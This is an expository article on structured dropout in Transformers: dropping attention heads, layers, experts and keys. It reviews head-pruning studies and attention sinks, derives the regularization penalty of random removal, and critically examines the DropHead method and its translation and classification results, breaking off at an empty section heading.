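# Structured dropout in Transformers: dropping heads, layers, experts and keys so that all parts learn

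## How a few parts of a Transformer come to do most of the work

A Transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, most often text, and almost all of today's large language models are Transformers. Structured dropout is a family of training methods that switch off some whole parts of the network at random at each training step, so that the remaining parts have to produce a usable answer without them. Researchers use these methods because a few parts of a trained Transformer often supply most of the useful output, and many others of the same kind could be removed with little effect on the output. Researchers call this pattern dominance, monopoly or collapse, depending on the paper.

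### Tokens, heads, layers and experts

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation, introduced the Transformer. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the original base model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token separately.

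Attention works by matching. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of the other tokens, divides by the square root of the key length d_k, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The result is the average of the values under those weights:

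Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

An attention head is one copy of this calculation with its own matrices. The base model has eight heads in each attention part, and each head outputs 64 numbers per token. A final matrix maps the heads' outputs back to the full 512 numbers. Because this step is linear, the attention output is a sum with one term per head, and removing a head deletes its term.

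Whole layers are removable for a different reason. Each part of a layer has a residual connection, which adds the part's output to its input instead of replacing the input. If a whole layer is removed, its input passes unchanged to the next layer, which can still use it.

Some Transformers also have mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called a router that selects which experts process each token. A router can end up sending most tokens to the same few experts, a failure known as routing collapse. Heads, layers and experts are all components here, meaning that any of them can be removed as a unit.

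### Ordinary dropout and the structured kind

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presents the standard method as a way to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. For each training example, the method sets each unit, a single number inside the network, to zero with a fixed probability. This prevents what the paper calls co-adaptation, in which training tunes a unit to correct the mistakes of one particular other unit.

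In the form now usual, with drop rate p, each output y gets a random mask m, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and the network uses

ỹ = m · y / (1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p rescales the outputs that survive. With p = 0.2, an output of 4 becomes 5 in 80% of training steps and 0 in the rest, so its average is still 4. Nothing is dropped at test time, and the rescaling keeps the inputs to the next stage at their average size in training. Only the average matches, so later nonlinear steps can still respond differently to a steady 4 than to a mixture of fives and zeros. Srivastava and colleagues instead left the surviving outputs unscaled in training and shrank the weights at test time. Their p is also the probability of keeping a unit rather than dropping it, which can confuse readers who compare papers.

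Structured dropout makes one random draw for a whole component, whereas ordinary dropout makes one for each output. If ordinary dropout with p = 0.1 is applied to the 64 outputs of a head, the chance of dropping all of them at once is 10⁻⁶⁴, so the other heads effectively never train without that head. With a single draw for the whole head at the same rate, they train without it in about a tenth of all steps.

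The benefits of structured dropout differ by method. The trained model may score better on its task, it may keep working when parts of it are removed, or its parts may contribute more evenly. None of these results implies the others, but papers that measure one often claim another.

### What happened when researchers removed heads

In 2019, two groups switched off heads in trained models to see how much performance would drop. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested a large English–French translation model and a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Both have six layers with 16 heads per attention part, and each decoder layer has an extra attention part that draws on the encoder's output.

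They began by ablating one head at a time and measuring the change in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. Only eight of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for four of those eight the score rose. The largest drop from removing a single head was 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05.

Being able to remove a single head without hurting performance is weak evidence that a few heads dominate, because the same would be true if sixteen heads shared a job evenly and with some overlap. To tell even sharing from dominance, one has to remove many heads together and check whether the effect on performance depends on which heads are removed.

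Michel and colleagues then removed all but the best head from one attention layer at a time. In most cases performance barely fell, and in BERT none of the losses was statistically significant. The largest loss, 13.56 BLEU, came from the translation model's last encoder–decoder attention layer. They had chosen each best head on the same data they used for scoring, which makes the results look better than they should, so they repeated the test and chose the heads on separate data. All of BERT's layers and half of the translation model's attention layers still showed no significant change, but the loss from the last encoder–decoder layer grew to 18.89 BLEU.

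Removing heads across the whole network required a ranking, because even 96 heads have far too many subsets to try. For this they imagined a mask m_h multiplying the output of head h, equal to 1 in the normal model, and asked how sharply the loss L, the model's error on an example x, responds to it:

I_h = E_x | ∂L(x) / ∂m_h |

Here E_x is the average over the data. By the chain rule, the expression equals E_x | Att_h(x)ᵀ · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x) |, the average absolute dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head therefore scores high if its output is large and lies in a direction that affects the loss. The absolute value stops examples on which the head helps from cancelling examples on which it hurts. A forward and a backward pass through the network give the scores for all heads at once. But the score is a derivative at m_h = 1, so it only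 approximates the effect of removing the head, which sets m_h to 0. It is also computed with all the other heads present, so two heads that could replace each other may both score high or both score low.

Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first, and could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm. After that, performance fell sharply. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) still uses a version of this score to choose which quarter of a model's heads to prune partway through pretraining.

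In *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2022) sorted the 144 heads of a translation model by I_h into eight groups of 18 and masked one group at a time. Masking the top group lowered BLEU sharply, but almost half of the heads were in groups that made almost no difference when masked. Since the groups were the same size, an even split of the work among heads cannot explain these results.

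Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the model adapt while they removed heads. They attached a learned gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of a trained English–Russian model and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The gates settled at almost fully open or almost fully shut. Removing 38 heads lowered the model's score by 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, keeping four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The 'heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed. Some of these attend to the neighbouring word, others to a grammatical partner such as a verb's subject, and one in the first layer to the rarest words in the sentence.

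Voita and colleagues cut 38 out of 48 heads and Michel and colleagues cut 20%, but the results do not conflict, because the tests differed. Michel and colleagues cut heads from all three kinds of attention with no retraining. Voita and colleagues cut only encoder heads in this test and retrained the encoder throughout, and some roles moved to surviving heads during the pruning. Their result therefore shows that ten encoder heads can be enough after retraining, but not that only ten were doing the work before pruning.

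After pruning heads in all three kinds of attention, they also trained models with the same reduced layouts from random initialization. Each kind began with 48 heads, and the smallest layout kept 5, 9 and 12 of them. With that layout, the pruned model reached 28.90 BLEU and the model trained from scratch reached 28.41, against 29.6 for the full model. The pruned model had trained for longer, which may explain some of the gap between the two. Still, the pruned heads seem to have helped somewhat while the model was learning.

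### Idle heads in large language models

In large language models, the clearest sign of an unused head is an attention sink. A head's softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Because that token's value vector is typically close to zero, these heads output almost nothing.

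Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of spotting idle heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input they scored every head, zeroed the outputs of those past a threshold, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On average they could zero about 12% of heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. The share ranged from under 6% in one Qwen model to over 20% in one version of OLMo-2. For most models the best sign of an idle head was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. Attention to the first token, the usual sign of an attention sink, identified fewer than 5% of heads.

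A developer could not delete these heads, because the set changes with every input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention earlier work on a head that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on computer code. Such a head is specialized for certain inputs rather than useless.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their attention to the beginning marker and permanently removed the highest-ranked ones without retraining. They left the first and last layers intact. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model must write out a solution.

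| Model | Multiple choice, before and after | Share of heads cut | GSM8K, before and after a 12.5% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 12.5% | 0.392 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.716 → 0.694 | 25% | 0.715 → 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.631 | 25% | 0.491 → 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 12.5% | 0.861 → 0.317 |

Whether a head can be removed without harm depends a good deal on the task. Removing an eighth of the Qwen model's heads barely changed its multiple-choice scores but cut its GSM8K score by more than half. Removing 25% of Llama's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.71 to 20.55.

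The safer reading of these two papers is that roughly an eighth of heads are idle on a typical MMLU question. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, cite them for the statement that zeroing over 25% of heads preserves accuracy. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report an average of half that, and Sok and colleagues report losses at 25%, small on some tests and large on others.

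Fu and colleagues also measured head activity in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In all three, some heads are consistently active while many others are barely active, a pattern they call head collapse. For an ordinary Transformer such as Llama, their importance score is one minus the average attention on the first token, the same signal that missed more than half of the idle heads in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The results still show that activity is uneven across heads, but not how much removing a given head would harm the model.

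Researchers also disagree about whether idle heads are redundant or could still learn something useful. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) studies models that use ALiBi, a scheme that weakens attention to distant tokens, and argues that their collapsed heads are dormant, not redundant. Removing one does little harm because it contributes little, but resetting its weights and training it briefly restores working attention and gives the model capacity it had never used. If this holds more widely, dominance by a few heads wastes trained parameters and is worth preventing, but preventing it gains little if the idle heads had nothing left to learn.

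### The feedback loop: what is measured and what is guessed

The usual explanation for dominance is a feedback loop. Some heads happen to be useful early in training, so the rest of the network adjusts to their output. These heads then receive more of the useful gradient, the signal used to update each weight, and improve further while the others fall behind. Sun and colleagues give the plainest version, though as speculation, comparing it to a footballer who favours the right foot, practises with it more, and is eventually held back by a weak left foot. Fu and colleagues suggest much the same for large language models.

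A feedback loop that keeps weak heads weak is possible in theory. Each head's output is multiplied by its own slice of the final matrix. The gradient for that slice grows with the size of the head's output, and the gradient for the head's query, key and value matrices passes back through the slice. A head with a small output and small weights in its slice therefore tends to get small gradients for both the slice and the other matrices. But most Transformers train with Adam, an optimizer that evens out much of this difference by adjusting each weight's update for the recent size of its gradients. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report how much gradient each head received, which is the measurement needed to test whether the loop occurs.

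Researchers have observed that the parts of a Transformer become more unequal in importance during training. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning test at successive points in the training of a smaller German–English model. In the first two epochs, or passes through the data, the model's BLEU score fell linearly as they removed heads, whatever the heads' importance scores, so the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85 to 90% of the model's BLEU score. Fu and colleagues found the same trend in language models of up to two billion parameters.

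Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) chose a high initial drop rate in *Scheduled DropHead* because, citing Michel and colleagues, they held that a few heads take over at the very start of training. But Michel and colleagues write that the important heads emerge early "but not immediately", and their results show hardly any ranking of heads in the first two epochs. A high drop rate at the start may still help, but it would be acting before the takeover begins.

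Growing inequality could also arise if the data held fewer distinct patterns than the model has heads, so it does not prove the loop. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a single attention layer that has to pick out the one informative token in a sequence of noise, a case simple enough to solve. At first all heads align with the average signal. Later they separate and take up further directions one after another, in an order determined by the signal's structure. The time before they separate grows with the logarithm of the vector length, as expected if tiny initial differences grow exponentially. This supports one part of the loop, the growth of a small early lead.

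The analysis offers less evidence for the other link, that leading heads keep the rest from learning. The layer it covers gives every head's output equal weight, so the rest of the network cannot adjust to favour one head, and there are no further layers in which such a preference could build up. The analysis does show that leftover heads can do harm, because under ordinary softmax they cannot switch off and they add noise to the answer. A more direct test would be to suppress the leading heads during training and see whether others take their place, which is close to what head dropping does.

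### Where the grouping comes from

Methods that drop heads, layers, experts and keys were developed separately. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) found that models converted to use two attention branches tended to ignore one of them. Their paragraph on related work lists the four kinds of dropping together as earlier ways to address similar "path collapse" elsewhere.

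The aim of making all parts learn fits DropHead, which Zhou and colleagues explicitly designed to keep a few heads from dominating. It fits layer dropping only loosely. Fan, Grave and Joulin dropped layers so that users could extract a shallower model from a deep one on demand. This requires a network that tolerates missing layers, but the layers may remain as unequal as before. Researchers who dropped experts did want to prevent collapse, but they also wanted to make training more efficient and improve accuracy. Key dropping began as a regularizer to prevent overfitting.

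Dropping keys also differs from dropping heads, layers or experts because it hides one token from the attention calculation for a step, while every head and layer stays in place and keeps training. It may spread attention more evenly across the input, but it doesn't spread work more evenly across the parts of the network.

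## Why random removal spreads the work

The effect of random removal is easiest to calculate in a model that sums its components' outputs, as an attention layer sums one term per head. There, removal acts as a penalty on having one component produce the whole output.

### The penalty in the simplest case

Suppose n components output the numbers f₁, …, fₙ, and their sum has to match a target y under squared error. If each component has its own dropout mask mᵢ, the rescaled prediction is

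ŷ = Σ mᵢfᵢ / (1 − p)

The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. Rescaling makes the average prediction Σ fᵢ. Each mask has variance p(1 − p), and division by (1 − p) turns this into a variance of fᵢ² · p/(1 − p) for component i. The masks are independent, so the variances add up:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (y − Σ fᵢ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σ fᵢ²

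The first term is the loss of the full model. It depends only on the total, so without dropout, all splits of the work with the same total have the same loss. The second term depends on the split. For a fixed total S, the sum of squares is at least S²/n, and it equals S²/n only when all n outputs are the same.

With y = 1 and p = 0.2, the factor p/(1 − p) is 0.25. If n components share the total S equally, the loss is (1 − S)² + 0.25 S²/n, which is smallest at S = 1/(1 + 0.25/n).

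| Components sharing equally | Best total | Output of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.970 | 0.121 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.985 | 0.062 | 0.015 |

The totals fall short of 1 because smaller outputs vary less when components drop out. The penalty therefore shrinks outputs as well as evening them out, and the shortfall remains at test time, when all components are present.

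Most of the gain comes from the first few components. Going from one to two lowers the loss by 0.089, but going from eight to sixteen lowers it by only 0.015. So even in this ideal case, if half of a model's heads are idle, using the idle heads would improve the model only slightly.

Gradient descent on the outputs themselves would also remove the differences between them. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to fᵢ is −2(y − Σ fⱼ) + 2(p/(1 − p))fᵢ. The first term is the same for every component, and the second pulls each output towards zero in proportion to its size, so an output that starts out larger than the others loses its lead. But real components compute their outputs using weights, and the feedback loop could operate through those weights.

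In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) included such weights in a linear network with one hidden layer. They measured a hidden unit's importance as the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. They proved that at any drop rate above zero, all hidden units have the same importance in every optimal network. When they trained networks with 20 and 80 hidden units, the variance in importance fell to zero, and it fell faster at higher drop rates.

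*On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout* (Pal, Lane and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to blocks of units that drop out together, which is closer to dropping heads. The penalty has the same form, with the squared size of a block's output in place of fᵢ². The paper proves that the blocks' outputs have equal size at the optimum, provided the drop rate rises with the number of blocks. At a fixed rate, a wide enough network can make the penalty arbitrarily small, and the table already shows this trend.

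The block formula also shows why ordinary dropout does little to prevent one head from dominating. Suppose one head produces the whole answer of 1 through 64 outputs that contribute 1/64 each. At p = 0.2, dropping those outputs independently adds a penalty of 0.25/64, or about 0.004, while dropping the whole head adds 0.25.

*DropBlock* (2018) makes a similar argument for image networks. Neighbouring units carry much the same information, so dropping scattered units removes little of it, whereas dropping a whole region forces the network to use other evidence. The method raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.51% to 78.13% on the ImageNet test. This gain does not show how evenly the network's parts shared the work.

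### Sharing the work without dividing it

Components can contribute equally by doing the same job (redundancy) or by doing different jobs (division of labour), and the penalty favours redundancy.

The difference appears once outputs are vectors, as they are for heads, and the penalty adds up their squared lengths. Suppose two heads must together produce the vector (1, 1):

- If one head outputs (1, 1) and the other nothing, the squared lengths add up to 2.
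- If one head outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), they also add up to 2.
- If both heads output (0.5, 0.5), they add up to 1.

When parts are dropped at random, splitting a task between two specialists gives the same average loss as leaving it all to one part. The loss is lower only when both parts learn the whole task, because if one is dropped, the other still supplies some of each half of the answer. With specialists, the dropped part's half is lost entirely.

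When units copy each other, the network can lose weaker patterns in the data. For example, a network with two hidden units might have two unrelated patterns to learn, one of strength 1 and the other of strength 0.1. Without dropout, each unit can learn one pattern. At p = 0.2, under the formula that Mianjy and colleagues derived, the optimum is for both units to learn the strong pattern, at strength 0.444 each, and neither learns the weak one. With sixteen units, the network also keeps the weak pattern, at a strength of 0.083, so redundancy does less harm in a model with spare components.

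A component can only copy work it is able to do. An attention head has one set of attention weights for each token, so it cannot put nearly all its weight on the previous word and nearly all of it on the verb's subject. If both jobs matter enough, some specialization has to remain. The theorem from Pal and colleagues allows this because it requires the blocks' outputs to be equal in size but not in content.

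Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to preserve differences between units. They argued that making many copies of each unit would be a poor defence against dropout, just as repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line, because better codes protect more information with the same number of symbols. The argument is persuasive when a network has more to represent than it has room for, but the two-unit example shows that copying can still work better when one pattern matters much more than the rest. Measuring how similar a Transformer's heads become is one way to find out which tendency prevails there.

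In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) write that they drop groups of weights, such as layers, "to induce group redundancy".

### Layers and other losses

The heads in one attention part fit the derivation fairly well because their outputs are added together, although later layers then process the sum. Whole layers fit it less well because removing an early layer changes the input and output of every later one. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the penalty to deep linear networks but leaves nonlinear networks and other losses as open questions.

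When a network has nonlinear steps, the extra term can lower the expected loss instead of acting as a penalty. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) gives an example of a small network that outputs 0 when the target is 8, so its squared error without dropout is 64. With dropout at p = 0.5, random removal sometimes produces a better answer, which lowers the expected loss to 54.

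Another example from Helmbold and Long shows that a network can withstand random removal without sharing the work equally. The network must output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when all are 0, while dropout removes inputs and hidden units at random. Helmbold and Long arranged the hidden units in groups, with the units of each group in a fixed order. A unit switches on only if its own input is present and all the earlier inputs are missing, so exactly one unit per group switches on unless all inputs are missing. With more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units, this design has a lower expected loss than any network without negative weights.

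When nothing is missing, however, the first unit in each group responds and the others, which are backups, output zero. Transformer layers could in principle behave the same way, with a later layer doing a job only when an earlier one is missing. Such a model would still function with layers removed, even though a few layers normally contributed most of its output.

The choice of loss matters too, because language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed the two-class version of this loss in a model that adds up weighted input features. If a feature contributes f to the model's score on some example, and the model gives one class the probability q, dropout adds a penalty of approximately

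½ · (p / (1 − p)) · q(1 − q) · f²

This is the earlier penalty with a new factor, q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the model gives both outcomes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%. Dropout therefore puts only a small penalty on a large weight if its feature is rarely active but leads to confident predictions. In a simulation with 50 rare useful features and 1,000 useless ones, dropout reached 73% accuracy on examples where some useful feature was active, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. If the result carries over to components, a head that specializes in a rare pattern would face less pressure to share its work than the squared-error analysis implies.

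The approximation understates the penalty when predictions are very confident, but the lowest expected loss can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, and n components add to the score for the correct one, with no limit on the size of their outputs. The loss can then approach zero unless all n components drop out at once, which leaves both classes equally likely. The lowest expected loss is pⁿ · ln 2, which at p = 0.2 is 0.139 for one component and 0.028 for two. Adding a second component helps even more here than under squared error, but two components with large and very unequal outputs do as well as two equal ones. The outputs also grow instead of shrinking. Cross-entropy therefore gives a weaker reason to expect equal shares than the squared-error formula does.

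### The average over many subnetworks

Srivastava and colleagues also explain dropout as a way to average many models using little compute, since a combination of models nearly always predicts better than a single one. A network with n removable units contains 2ⁿ subnetworks, which share their weights. Each training step updates one of them, and at test time the full network approximates their average.

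Baldi and Sadowski proved in *Understanding Dropout* that a full network with no nonlinear steps gives exactly this average. For networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, they showed that the full network gives a close approximation, which gets worse as the subnetworks' outputs vary more. Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on handwritten digits by sampling subnetworks and averaging their predictions. They needed about 50 samples per image to match a single pass through the full network, and further samples brought no clear improvement.

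The averaging and penalty explanations of dropout describe the same calculation. In the formula for squared error, the first term is the loss of the average model, and the second measures how much the subnetworks' predictions differ. Baldi and Sadowski derived the corresponding result for gradients. Averaging helps most when the models differ, but the penalty favors subnetworks with similar predictions.

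Dropping whole components leaves far fewer subnetworks to train than dropping individual units. An attention layer with eight heads has 256 subnetworks, while 512 separate units have 2⁵¹², most of which would never come up in training. With a drop probability of 0.2, all eight heads are present in about 17% of steps, and each particular head is the only one missing in about 4%. Training therefore directly improves the versions of the model that someone might later use, such as Fan and colleagues' subnetworks of different depths.

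Under the averaging account, a model trained by dropping whole components should keep working after similar removals. The components need not share the work equally, since a model with a dominant head and a good backup would also keep working. There is also less assurance that the full model matches the average of its subnetworks, because removing a whole head can change the next layer's input much more than removing scattered numbers.

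### Preventing co-adaptation

Srivastava and colleagues thought that dropout probably works mainly by breaking up co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on one another. These dependencies arise because each unit's gradient is computed with the behaviour of all the others held fixed, and they can fail on new data. They compare co-adaptation to a conspiracy that needs fifty people to play their parts, which is more fragile than ten conspiracies of five. At a dropout rate of p = 0.2, all the units in a group of five are present in 33% of training steps, but all the units in a group of fifty are present in only about one step in 70,000.

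The evidence came from two small networks trained to reconstruct images of digits, one with dropout and one without. Each had 256 hidden units, and their reconstruction errors were similar. Judged by eye, many units in the dropout network detected edges, strokes or spots, while single units in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. The units' average activity was also lower with dropout, at about 0.7 compared with 2.0. This fits the shrinking expected from the penalty, although a unit's contribution also depends on its outgoing weights.

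Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to attention heads, arguing that every head has to encode something useful because any head may be missing. If so, heads that serve only to correct particular other heads should become rare, and a head should remain useful whichever others are present. One could test this by ablating the same head while different sets of other heads are present and comparing the losses. The prediction is about how heads depend on one another, not how much each contributes, so a head can be useful on its own and still contribute very little.

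Dropout also does not remove every kind of co-adaptation. Helmbold and Long say the negative weights in their example are arguably co-adapted, since each backup unit is useful only because of how it fits with the others. Wager and colleagues note that the rare features dropout favours are those "positively co-adapted with other features", which together allow confident predictions. Heads trained with dropout may therefore still work in groups, as long as each group still works when one of its heads is missing.

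## Dropping attention heads on a schedule: DropHead

DropHead applies dropout to whole attention heads, at a rate that changes during training. Zhou and colleagues wanted it to keep a few heads from dominating, reduce overfitting, and make trained models easier to prune. It raised scores in translation and text classification. Their case for the schedule is weaker, because their comparison of schedules fits poorly with their reason for starting at a high drop rate.

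### The algorithm

In each training step, an attention layer with H heads does the following:

1. It draws a mask value for each head, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
2. It multiplies each head's whole output by the head's mask value, so a dropped head outputs zeros for every token.
3. It multiplies the result by H/K, where K is the number of heads that survived.

As with ordinary dropout, none of this happens at test time.

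The large translation Transformer has 16 heads per attention layer. With a drop probability of p = 0.2, an average of 12.8 heads remain, and exactly 12 remain in about a fifth of draws. When 12 remain, the layer multiplies their output by 16/12, or about 1.33, and the other four get no gradient in that step.

Ordinary dropout would scale the output by 1.25 here, however many heads remained. If every head outputs 1, the full layer's total is 16. With 12 heads remaining, DropHead gives 12 × 1.33 ≈ 16, while ordinary dropout's constant factor gives 12 × 1.25 = 15.

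This small difference changes the penalty that random removal adds under squared error. With K survivors, the rescaled total is H times the average of a random sample of K heads. Its variance is

H² (1/K − 1/H) · Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² / (H − 1)

where f̄ is the mean output of all H heads. For 16 heads at p = 0.2, averaging over K gives a penalty of about 0.29 Σ(fᵢ − f̄)², compared with 0.25 Σfᵢ² for the constant factor. DropHead's factor penalizes only the differences between heads and, unlike the constant factor, does not shrink the total. When the outputs are vectors, the penalty grows with their distance from the average vector, and it disappears only if all heads produce the same vector. In this simplified setting, then, DropHead favours redundancy at least as strongly as ordinary rescaling does.

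The paper's description of DropHead has two problems that affect implementation. Zhou and colleagues write that each mask value follows a Bernoulli(p) distribution, where p is the drop rate. A Bernoulli(p) variable equals 1 with probability p, so a literal implementation at p = 0.2 would keep only a fifth of the heads on average. The distribution should be Bernoulli(1 − p). The formula is also undefined if every head drops out, because K is then zero. At p = 0.2, the chance of this is about 7 in a trillion with 16 heads but 1 in 625 with four, so small models need a rule for this case, such as redrawing the mask.

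### The V-shaped schedule

In preliminary experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that a constant drop rate was not the best choice. Earlier schedules for structured dropout, including the one for DropBlock, started at zero and rose. DropHead's schedule starts at its peak, falls to zero, and climbs back to the same peak by the end of training. If T is the total number of steps and W is the number of warmup steps, the rate at step t is

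p(t) = p_max · (1 − t/W) during warmup

p(t) = p_max · (t − W)/(T − W) afterwards

Warmup is the first part of training, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises from near zero to its highest value. Zhou and colleagues tied the falling part of the DropHead schedule to warmup and used the same peak drop rate at both ends of the schedule to avoid adding more settings to tune.

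They gave a reason for each part of the V-shaped schedule. The high rate at the start should stop a few heads from becoming dominant, so that most heads learn something useful. The low rate in the middle lets the model fit its training data. The rise at the end is meant to limit overfitting, which they intuitively expected to set in during the later epochs.

The schedule is V-shaped, but the falling part can be very short. Zhou and colleagues say they generally followed the original Transformer's settings, which for the large model are 4,000 warmup steps out of 300,000. If they kept those numbers, the drop rate falls for only 1.3% of training. During warmup, the drop rate is also highest when the learning rate is lowest, so the steps with the most dropping change the weights least. Weighting each warmup step by its learning rate gives an average drop rate of a third of the peak, or about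 0.07 for a peak of 0.2.

### Translation results

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the large Transformer on WMT14 English–German, which has about 4.5 million sentence pairs. They also trained a version with 32 heads per layer, each half as wide to keep the number of parameters the same. The DropHead rate was 0.2.

| Training method | BLEU, 16 heads | BLEU, 32 heads | Perplexity, 16 heads | Perplexity, 32 heads |
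|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout on the heads | 28.7 | 28.4 | 4.32 | 4.39 |
| Ordinary dropout on attention | 28.7 | 28.5 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| DropHead, constant rate | 29.2 | 29.3 | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| DropHead, V-shaped schedule | 29.4 | 29.6 | 4.08 | 4.02 |

With 16 heads, dropping whole heads at a constant rate raised BLEU by 0.5, while ordinary dropout on the attention layers gave no gain. Dropping heads on a schedule added another 0.2. Combining scheduled DropHead with ordinary attention dropout gave 29.4 BLEU, the same as scheduled DropHead alone.

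The 32-head column is more interesting for the question of dominance. Splitting the same parameters into twice as many heads lowered BLEU by 0.3 without DropHead but raised it by 0.2 with scheduled DropHead. This could be because DropHead made the extra heads useful, or because the same drop rate causes less disruption when there are more heads and each contributes less.

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of 0.9 BLEU on this task in their published abstract, but scheduled DropHead gained 0.7 with 16 heads and 1.2 with 32. The 0.9 fits the gap between the best 32-head model and the 16-head baseline, but that comparison changes both the number of heads and the training method.

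A more serious problem is that the DropHead runs also used a lower rate of ordinary dropout in the feed-forward layers than the baseline did. Zhou and colleagues reduced it from 0.3 to 0.2 because this gave better results on their development set. This was reasonable, since DropHead already regularizes the model, but they do not report a baseline with feed-forward dropout at 0.2 and no DropHead. Without that run, we cannot tell how much of the gain of 0.5 or 0.7 BLEU comes from dropping heads. The lower ordinary rate could account for some of it, since moving that rate from 0.1 to 0.2 changed BLEU by 0.3 in the original experiments on the smaller base Transformer. The comparison with ordinary attention dropout does not resolve this either, unless those runs also used the lower feed-forward rate.

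### Text classification, with and without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues next tested DropHead on seven classification datasets, at a rate of 0.1. They fine-tuned BERT-base, which had been pretrained without DropHead, and also trained a six-layer Transformer from random initialization. The table compares accuracy without DropHead and with scheduled DropHead.

| Dataset | BERT, before and after | No pretraining, before and after |
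|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.60 → 95.48 | 90.85 → 91.95 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.61 → 97.92 | 95.61 → 96.21 |
| AG's News (topics) | 94.75 → 94.95 | 91.08 → 91.74 |
| DBPedia (topics) | 99.30 → 99.41 | 98.69 → 98.91 |
| TREC (question types) | 97.20 → 97.60 | 94.60 → 95.20 |
| Yahoo! Answers (topics) | 77.58 → 77.93 | 73.15 → 74.41 |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.73 → 90.92 | 86.52 → 87.20 |

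All fourteen results improved, by an average of 0.35 points for BERT and 0.73 for the model without pretraining. Only two gains reached a full point, so the abstract's figure of "around 1.0 accuracy" is somewhat high.

The schedule contributed little. A constant rate already gave average gains of 0.28 and 0.68 points, and the BERT model did slightly better on Yahoo! Answers with the constant rate than with the schedule.

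BERT gained less from DropHead than the model without pretraining did, but it also made fewer errors to begin with, so it had less room to improve. On Yelp, DropHead removed 0.31 points of error from BERT and 0.60 from the other model, about 13% of the errors in each case. Across the seven datasets, scheduled DropHead removed an average of 9.5% of BERT's errors and 10.1% of the other model's. Zhou and colleagues suspected that BERT gained less because its dominant heads had already formed during pretraining, without DropHead to prevent it. But the difference in starting error could also explain the gap between the two columns, so the gap is not clear evidence that DropHead works by stopping dominance early.

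By that measure there is hardly a gap to explain, though the results vary by dataset. On AG's News, Yahoo! Answers and SNLI, the share of errors removed was two to three times as large without pretraining, while on IMDB and TREC it was larger for BERT. The two models also differed in depth and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The suspicion may still be right, but checking it would require measuring how dominant BERT's heads are before and after fine-tuning with DropHead.

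### Removing the dominant heads

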